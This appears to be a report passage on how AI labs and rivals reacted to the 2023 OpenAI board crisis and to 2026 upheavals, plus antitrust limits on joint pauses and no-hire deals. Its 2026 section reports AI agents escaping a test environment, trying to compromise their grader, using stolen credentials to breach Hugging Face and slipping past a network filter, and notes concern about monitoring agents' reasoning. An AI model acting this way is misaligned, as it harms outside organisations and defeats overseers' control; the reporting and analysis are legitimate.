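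Their least controversial recommendation is to invest in military channels to Russia that officers could use to discuss the safety of its nuclear weapons if control began to break down. These channels need to be in place before a crisis. In October 2020, Milley's call came eight days after Esper's instruction, even though the American and Chinese militaries already had a video link. During the 2023 mutiny, Prigozhin's men got most of the way to Moscow in one day.

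## How other companies responded when OpenAI dismissed its chief executive in 2023

Within three days of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissing its chief executive, other companies were offering jobs to its staff. By contrast, foreign governments had done little beyond sending messages during the Wagner mutiny five months earlier.

OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company and had a duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and supplied the computers that OpenAI used to train its models, but had no seat on the board.

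### From 17 to 22 November

Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The board dismisses Altman and puts Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in temporary charge. Greg Brockman, the president, resigns | Microsoft hears minutes before the public does |
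| Saturday 18 | Staff and investors press the board to take Altman back | Microsoft prepares to hire OpenAI's leaders and staff |
| Sunday 19 | Talks fail, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch | Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announces that Altman and Brockman will join his company |
| Monday 20 | More than 700 of 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board reinstates Altman | Salesforce offers to match researchers' pay |
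| Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 | Altman returns, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board | Nadella welcomes the new board |

The directors gave no examples that week of what Altman had done, and some people guessed that OpenAI had made a frightening discovery. Later testimony points to distrust of Altman himself. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirms that he wrote the three outside directors a memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* adds that the memo ran to 52 pages and that many of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever hid the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear". He had been considering his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’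 OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The board did not share this evidence with outsiders. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and suspected "jealousies", Courthouse News reported. The board's silence gave Microsoft, its most important partner, little reason to take its side.

### Microsoft's offer

Altman never took the job that Nadella had announced for him. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 that Microsoft had begun a backup plan within 24 hours of the dismissal. Under the plan, if the crisis got worse, Microsoft would bring OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff into an organisation it controlled.

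Nadella said he made the offer partly because he feared that employees would leave en masse, which would hurt both companies. He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported. Redmond Magazine's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft Role* (2026) also mentions his concern that the team might go to a rival. At the same time, he was trying to help Altman return, because he thought that would make OpenAI function again. The offer therefore protected Microsoft if the talks failed and put more pressure on the board to reach an agreement.

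Microsoft was a defendant in Musk's suit, so Nadella had reason to describe his actions as defensive. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Microsoft's lawyers kept reminding jurors that the company had nothing to do with much of the quarrel. Yet Microsoft had long worried about depending on OpenAI. GeekWire describes an internal email from April 2022 in which Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Hiring all of OpenAI's staff would have solved that problem too. The jury sided with OpenAI, but the suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle who was right in November 2023.

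Microsoft's offer is hard to classify as either pressure or accommodation, because helping one side of a divided lab usually puts pressure on the other. The offer helped Altman and the staff but made things harder for the directors, who were legally in charge.

### Recruiters and customers

Other companies tried to hire OpenAI's staff. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, promised to match the full pay and shares of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned. He extended the offer to employees whose American visas might depend on their jobs at OpenAI, and invited people to write to him directly. People at Meta and Nvidia advertised openings without making such broad offers. The Information reported that two smaller AI companies, Cohere and Adept, made a fresh effort to recruit from OpenAI.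 Google DeepMind received more CVs from OpenAI employees than usual, so some were already looking for other jobs before any rival approached them.

If many people had accepted, these offers could have split the teams that built and tested OpenAI's models among Salesforce, Cohere and Adept. Microsoft, by contrast, was offering to move those teams together.

Customers initiated much of the reported contact with OpenAI's competitors. Reporters wrote at the time that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Many of them probably wanted a second supplier in case OpenAI's service stopped. Nadella testified that he had tried to assure Microsoft's customers, many of whom used OpenAI's models, that the service would continue. Anthropic released its Claude 2.1 model on 21 November, though the date alone does not show that it rushed the release. Altman said after his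 return that OpenAI had not lost a single customer, but outsiders could not check this claim.

### Who approached whom about a merger

Anthropic was the competitor best placed to take advantage of OpenAI's trouble. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI in 2020 with several colleagues after disagreements over safety. On 20 November The Information reported that OpenAI's board had approached him about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. He quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral said he had also declined the merger. Palazzolo wrote in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the merger idea had not got very far. These reports all relied on unnamed sources.

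In a deposition made public two years later, Sutskever said that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, The Information reported, and that the talks ended because of practical obstacles. He had opposed the idea himself, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary, he named Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but in the deposition he said he did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

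Toner replied publicly that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. Sutskever was under oath, but he was describing a frantic weekend two years earlier, and he had broken with the other directors before it was over. Toner was not under oath, but she was better placed to know what she had done. The accounts agree that the directors talked to Anthropic after dismissing Altman and that nothing came of it. It is unclear from them who first proposed a merger and how many directors wanted one.

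Amodei's refusal is weak evidence that Anthropic chose to spare a weakened competitor, because the practical difficulties of a merger were reason enough to refuse. If Sutskever is right, Anthropic was interested but saw such difficulties. Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, while Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so a merger would have needed agreement among competitors. Amodei would also have taken over a staff that was about to revolt. He may have cared about OpenAI's independence as well.

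### Why the board gave way

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees changed what would happen if neither the board nor the staff backed down. Without it, an employee who resigned might have lost shares that staff were about to sell in a deal valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, so the directors could reasonably have hoped that most people would complain and stay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an employee values working at OpenAI without Altman at 60 and leaving at 40, so her threat to leave is a bluff. If Microsoft then offers her a job with the same colleagues and matching pay, leaving might be worth 75, and she would carry out the threat. Suppose also that the directors value keeping control of a working company at 10, giving way at 4, and keeping control of an empty one at 0. They hold out as long as they think the staff are bluffing. Once they believe the threat, they are choosing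 between 4 and 0, so they give way.

In their letter, the staff said Microsoft had assured them that there were positions for everyone. This mattered more than an ordinary job offer, because an OpenAI researcher could already find work elsewhere but could not easily find a place for the whole team. The more colleagues she expected to leave, the less sense it made to stay. Microsoft had not publicly confirmed the assurance when Jones wrote on Monday, but the next day its chief technology officer posted that anyone who needed a job could have one at matching pay.

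The offer also weakened the board's best reason for holding out. According to the New York Times, Toner had told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That argument works if ending the company would slow or stop work the directors thought unsafe. But if 700 people moved to Microsoft, which already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, they would continue the same work where the non-profit had no authority.

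Hetzner (2023) wrote in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that Nadella had "forced the board's hand". That is probably right, but the job guarantee was not the only pressure. Investors wanted Altman back, and OpenAI could not train its models without Microsoft's computers. Murati had supplied evidence against Altman but then backed his return. Toner said in a deposition, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had publicly defended the dismissal, fewer people might have signed the letter.

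Some of the staff may also have been bluffing. An OpenAI employee told Business Insider that December that nobody had wanted to work at Microsoft. But the directors could find out only by refusing to give way and seeing who resigned, and if the staff were not bluffing, the directors would have lost the company.

### Whether Altman's return made OpenAI safer

Altman's return kept together the people who understood OpenAI's models, including those who tested them for dangerous behaviour. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya warned that a failed OpenAI would "scatter teams everywhere" and create more competition. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University said that splitting up the staff would slow innovation for anyone who greatly valued having them in one place. Hetzner quotes both men, neither of whom was talking about safety. A breakup might have left more time for testing by slowing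 progress, or less by adding competitors. Nadella did argue that the outcome was an improvement, and called the new board a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, said he regretted his part and would do everything he could to reunite the company.

How much this helped depends on how good the surviving safeguards were. In Lopatto's (2026) report on the trial, Toner described the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests there was something worth preserving, but not a great deal. OpenAI later disbanded several of its safety teams and their leaders left, so much of it did not last.

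Toner and McCauley argued the opposite in The Economist in May 2024, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and the company's investors had agreed that its Charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes. Yet three of the four directors who used that power lost their seats within five days, and only D'Angelo stayed on. McCauley resigned after Altman's reinstatement, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and Hetzner described the two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, as friendlier to investors. A later board that worried about a chief executive's honesty would know that most of the directors who dismissed Altman had lost their seats.

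The directors arguably weakened their own position by removing a popular leader without preparing the staff, choosing a willing successor or explaining themselves to Microsoft. A board that took those steps might succeed, so the crisis does not prove that an AI lab's board cannot dismiss its chief executive. But Sutskever wanted secrecy because he believed Altman would defeat any move he heard about, and a board can hardly consult hundreds of employees in secret.

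The two sides are comparing Altman's return with different alternatives. His return was probably safer than most of the staff suddenly moving to Microsoft, where a board that put the mission first would have had no control over them. But it probably left a weaker check on a powerful chief executive than if the dismissal had stood. Microsoft's offer made a mass move more likely and a lasting dismissal much less likely, so the offer helped create the danger that the reinstatement averted. Nadella would answer that the staff might have left anyway, for Google or for a new company under Altman. The number who signed the letter makes this plausible, though not certain.

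The structure that gave the directors their power has since changed. The non-profit still controls OpenAI under a restructuring agreed in October 2025. But *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published a year later, points out that nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

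In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had already promised to help a competitor under certain conditions. It was concerned that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

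OpenAI's promise to help is meant to give a developer that is ahead less reason to cut its tests short to stay in front. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was careful enough and close enough to success, so a competitor could not safely rely on the promise.

The Charter's promise did not apply in November 2023. OpenAI was generally thought to be ahead of Anthropic, and there was no agreed finding that Anthropic was more likely than not to build AGI within two years. Only a competitor's success could trigger the promise, so OpenAI's own disorder did not count. The Charter also did not require Anthropic, Microsoft or Salesforce to help OpenAI or to leave its staff alone. A merger under Amodei would have somewhat resembled what the promise describes, since OpenAI would have stopped competing with a company that stressed safety, but the directors were looking for a new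 chief executive.

OpenAI's position on the promise is now unclear. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles on 26 April 2026 without repeating the promise. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could include a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to give up its own project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That interpretation goes a little further than the documents support, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the promise intact, but OpenAI's *Public policy* page names the five newer principles as guiding how it builds AI.

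Even if the promise still holds, OpenAI may be unable to tell when to keep it. The day before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach to AI was safe. He replied, "I don't know," and added that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

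## How rivals responded to upheaval at OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026

OpenAI's next upheaval began with its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, hundreds of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Over the next three months, OpenAI paused training more than once, abandoned a planned release and dismissed three safety researchers. Its competitors were also unsettled. Google DeepMind changed its leader in August, and Anthropic had to admit to break-ins by its own models.

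### The breach and the pauses

*AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes how the breach happened. OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 agents could exploit software flaws. Roughly 95% of them ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents escaped their closed environment, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. According to the Associated Press (2026), they used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face and look for information they needed for their task. The breach is more like the U-2 incidents of 1962, in which forces acted without orders or by mistake, than a leader's gamble.

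OpenAI said on 7 August that it had paused internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet new security controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to the training that prepares models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that let them operate software tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

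OpenAI slowed down when it was in trouble, at least for a time. This is a poor test of whether leaders gamble when their jobs are at risk, because Altman did not appear close to losing his.

### Whether rivals timed their releases to OpenAI's trouble

Competitors released several models in the same weeks.

| Dates in 2026 | OpenAI | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 11-13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
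| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during tests |
| 7-18 August | Pauses some work on Astra, then announces the two-week halt | Meta releases Muse Glimmer (10 August) |
| 28 August-3 September | Resumes its largest training run and begins releasing Astra | Anthropic reports pauses of its own (31 August) and releases Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September); Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September) |
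| 12-15 September | Altman backs Amodei's call to slow down | Amodei makes the call; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not join it |
| 20-28 September | Pauses more training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| 30 September-1 October | Dismisses three safety researchers | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |

Training and testing a frontier model usually takes months, so no competitor could have built one in response to events a few weeks old. At most, it could have moved a launch date. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about three days before OpenAI's larger pause became public, so it could have been exploiting that pause only if it had private information. It released Fable 5.1 after OpenAI had resumed its big training run and two days before Astra came out, which looks like ordinary competition for attention. Anthropic had also released models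 in June and July, so its two September releases continued its existing pace or sped it up slightly.

Argon is the hardest case, because Google announced it five days after news of the pause and two days after news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But Google was already in a hurry before July. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report, says that co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees in April to move faster, as Anthropic pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini by two months because the model lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. It is not clear whether that model was Argon. Google also limited who could use Argon at first, which would have been a poor way to win over OpenAI's customers.

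Better evidence that rivals exploited OpenAI's upheaval would be a competitor cutting its own safety tests short to get ahead while OpenAI was stalled, but outsiders cannot see how long those tests took. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security. This suggests Meta did not cut its tests short, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

Competitors also gained an advantage by carrying on as planned while OpenAI was paused. Anthropic came closest to matching the pause when it halted outside cyber tests and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. But it did this after its own models had broken into three organisations, so it had sufficient reason to pause even if OpenAI had not.

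### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for immediate action because AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and the Hugging Face breach had shown that the industry's safeguards were inadequate. According to Holland & Knight's summary, he proposed that labs first let independent evaluators work inside them. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on checkpoints requiring a model with a given dangerous ability to pass certain safety tests before anyone developed it further. They might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, governments would extend the arrangement worldwide, with inspections.

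Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, but neither company committed to the checkpoints.

Amodei used a competitor's failure to argue for the proposal, but the proposal was not new. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an Anthropic essay, published before the breach, which said the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The essay said Anthropic would not do so alone because a pause by one lab would change who was in front without giving the world time to deliberate.

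Anthropic's call could be read as accommodation, since a general slowdown would have kept OpenAI from falling behind while it repaired its safeguards. But Anthropic was near the front, and a leader gains if everyone slows together and the ranking stays the same. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, raised this objection, calling the plan the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both readings fit what Anthropic did, but its commitment to evaluators is better evidence of good faith because it did not depend on what competitors did.

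The call was unfriendly to China, whatever it meant for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that the essay explicitly mentioned a wish to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Any Chinese lab invited to join the plan's third step would know that the second step was meant to keep it behind.

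On 15 September, Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and gave Meta's delay of its own model as the example to follow. He was refusing to coordinate, but he did not commit Meta to racing ahead. Sceptics of joint action often recommend this approach, in which each company stops when its own product is unsafe. It works only if each company can be trusted to notice the danger and accept the losses from stopping alone. Felstead points out that in 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause for six months, and no lab did.

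### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the start of October, less than three weeks after Altman pledged to let in outside evaluators. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR had investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's request, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had managed programmes on the safety team.

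OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work depended on. The Associated Press reported that the company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish details. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, writes that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

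The researchers replied in a four-page letter on 8 October. Each said they had been given a different reason for being fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers said board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts.

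Korbak thought the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Developers can often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and the three worried that newer designs would make this harder.

An outsider cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers know only what it told them. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, because of OpenAI's record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it does not rule out a dismissal for a genuine breach. Mowshowitz also quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with a safety organisation. That report fits Korbak's account of what he heard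 better than it fits OpenAI's statement to Forlini.

The dismissals also mattered to competitors because, according to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. A lab that wanted to cooperate with OpenAI on this had lost one of the people it would have dealt with, much as the PLA lost a trusted contact when Trump dismissed Esper. The researchers themselves feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext to give METR less access. According to Wang, OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter.

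Competitors put pressure on OpenAI to keep its staff even without an offer like Microsoft's in 2023. Curi (2026) explains in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. She also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised.

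This pressure favours safety only if worried researchers can move to a more careful lab. Even at Anthropic, which might seem the obvious choice, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and publicly attacked the lab's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. That summer, over a thousand lab employees signed a petition asking for government help to slow AI development. Wang roughly guesses that they made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab staff. With discontent so widespread, staff moves between labs would have changed less than they might have in 2023.

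### Google DeepMind's change of leader

On 5 August, between the breach and OpenAI's first announced pause, Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. Hassabis, who had co-founded the lab before Google bought it in 2014, became its chair, with fewer management duties, and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. At the same time, Gemini's two original technical leads quit to found a company. One was Jeff Dean, who had joined Google in 1999 as its 30th employee.

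Reporters gave several reasons for the change. Seven people familiar with Gemini's development told Reuters that Alphabet was trying to regain the lead in AI models, which Gemini had held briefly in November 2025. Google also moved some teams out of DeepMind and into the main company, so the lab lost more of its independence. The Week's *Google* (2026), a digest of press comment, quotes Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, who wrote that people close to DeepMind "suspect a fallout between the top brass". CNBC's Arjun Kharpal thought Google wanted to make more money from AI while investors were questioning its spending of about $205 billion a year. These explanations are compatible, since a company that wanted to sell more AI might well have quarrelled with a leader who preferred science. However, the account of a quarrel rests on the suspicions of unnamed people.

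OpenAI and Anthropic each hired a top DeepMind researcher six weeks before the leadership change, so neither was taking advantage of a leadership dispute that had become public. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported on 22 June that Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, was leaving for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic within the same week. Jumper led the work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for it.

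They were hiring from a lab under strain, though, since Brin's appeal to staff in April was a sign that Google thought it was losing. The two men may have left because they saw trouble coming, or their departure may have helped cause it, since losing a co-leader of Gemini to OpenAI would strengthen the case for new management. The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way a competitor's recruiting can weaken a lab well before outsiders would call it unstable.

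The people who left with Dean in August joined a new company, and Alphabet invested in it. The investment let Alphabet keep a stake in their work, which it could no longer direct, and gave it less reason to treat them as enemies.

It is hard to tell how competitors responded to the change at DeepMind. Their August and September releases also coincided with OpenAI's troubles, so the dates may reflect either lab's difficulties or neither. The clearest effect was on cooperation. When Hassabis backed Amodei's call in September, he no longer ran DeepMind day to day, and the people who did had orders to catch up. His support was therefore weaker evidence of what Google would do than it would have been in July.

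### Nvidia after Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after press reports about his personal relationships. One was with a former executive of a Nvidia customer whom American officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies the spying allegation. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily, and Nvidia had named no successor.

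Investors reacted within hours. They sold Nvidia and bought its competitors AMD and Broadcom, but the published figures conflict.

| Report | Nvidia | AMD | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Business Times Australia, morning trading | Down 8.18% | Up about 3% | Up as much as 6% |
| Mint, during the session | Down at most 4.34% | Up 5.86% | Up 5.54% |
| Ruchica S | Down 14% | Up | Up |

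International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns* gives prices as well as percentages, and the two match, since a fall of $14.21 from $173.73 is 8.18%. The 14% in Ruchica S (2026), *Nvidia Fell 14% After Jensen Huang Quit. Why Did AMD Rise?*, may come from mistaking the fall in dollars for a percentage, though that is a guess. If Nvidia was down 8.18% in the morning, Mint's *NVIDIA stock crash* is wrong that it fell by at most 4.34% that day. The reported rises at AMD and Broadcom may differ only because the reporters checked prices at different times. All three reports agree on the direction. At the morning price, Nvidia had lost roughly $350 billion in value since the previous day.

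Share prices reflected what investors expected customers to do, but there was much less evidence of what customers did. Analysts predicted that customers would spread their orders among more suppliers, but one, Ming-Chi Kuo, thought the change would not affect Nvidia's products or competitiveness until 2028 at the earliest. Many customers also depended on Nvidia for money. Daily Sabah reported that Nvidia had promised to buy $10 billion of shares in Anthropic's stock-market launch and had guaranteed more than $100 billion of financing for an OpenAI data centre. It also owned nearly 13% of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and whose shares fell by almost 7%. These customers had little to gain from making Nvidia's troubles worse. Musk said it would be "an honor" to hire Huang, though hiring a leader who has already left does a company less harm than hiring away its remaining engineers.

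For governments, the main issue was the sale of chips to China. Huang had persuaded Trump to allow some sales of high-end chips to China despite export controls, and he left days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a think tank, expected the scandal to prompt lawmakers to seek tighter controls. She also suspected that Chinese AI companies would hurry to secure computing power abroad before that happened, according to Business Standard's *Fallout from Nvidia scandal may dampen investor exuberance around AI boom*. Neither government had yet acted on these forecasts.

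### Agreements not to hire each other's staff

Under US law, each leading lab could have decided on its own not to recruit from OpenAI or DeepMind during the upheaval, but agreeing with the others to hold back would have been legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements not to recruit, because employers compete for workers.

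Technology companies have broken this rule before. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled and gave up the practice. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to workers who said the promises had held down their pay. Since 2016 the department has said it may prosecute such agreements as crimes, though it has lost most of the cases it has taken to trial.

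There is an exception for restrictions that a lawful joint project reasonably needs. If two labs each lent engineers to a shared safety team, they could probably agree not to recruit those engineers from each other while the project lasted, but they could not use the project to justify a general agreement not to recruit each other's staff.

This makes it difficult to reassure a troubled competitor. A lab can legally stop recruiting from it without saying so, but the competitor may not notice or may doubt that the restraint will last. A public promise would be more convincing, but if it invites other labs to do the same, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, may treat the invitation as illegal even if nobody accepts it.

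### Agreements to slow down together

American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause in developing and releasing AI models could look very much like an agreement to limit output.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a judge might be more lenient about AI, because its risks could be catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a lab's lawyers would have to advise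 it to risk years of litigation, and triple damages if it lost, in the hope of such leniency.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs bind themselves. Labs that sign a contract to stop together may be breaking the law, but if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge in court. Felstead notes that commitment, notification, checking and penalties would each make a pause more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

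European law has a similar precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the AI labs, which wanted to slow dangerous development, the carmakers had slowed a safety improvement. But the case shows that regulators may punish an agreement about the pace of technical development even if it doesn't mention prices.

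Subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which makes paid subscriptions worth less. As evidence they cite the four leaders' statements of 12 September and the employees' petition in July. They accept that any company may slow down on its own. An agreement will be difficult to prove, since competitors may publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. The case was still open on 16 November, when Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the others.

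Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulation together, because the combination could protect them from newcomers.

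Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports similar doubts among other current and former officials, who still left room for cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not forbid genuine joint work on safety and security. Under a 2014 policy statement, companies may already share technical information about cyberattacks. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk. If he is right, the labs were helping one another while their products competed and OpenAI was recovering from the breach.

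| What labs might do | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| One lab pauses, or stops recruiting from a competitor, by its own decision | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Labs share details of attacks, software flaws and defences | Low, if they leave out prices, plans and release dates |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test can hold back another's product |
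| Labs agree to pause training or delay releases | High |
| Labs agree not to hire each other's staff | High, unless a lawful joint project needs it |
| Labs stop because a statute requires it | Low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Lawyers disagree about how far labs can cooperate without breaking antitrust law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The government is partly responsible for the uncertainty. The American Action Forum, a think tank, notes that the two antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and then began work on replacements. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special protection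 at all.

A lab can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favourable answer would make a federal case unlikely, but it would not stop state attorneys general or the labs' customers from suing. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting.

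## Whether falling behind makes AI developers take more risks

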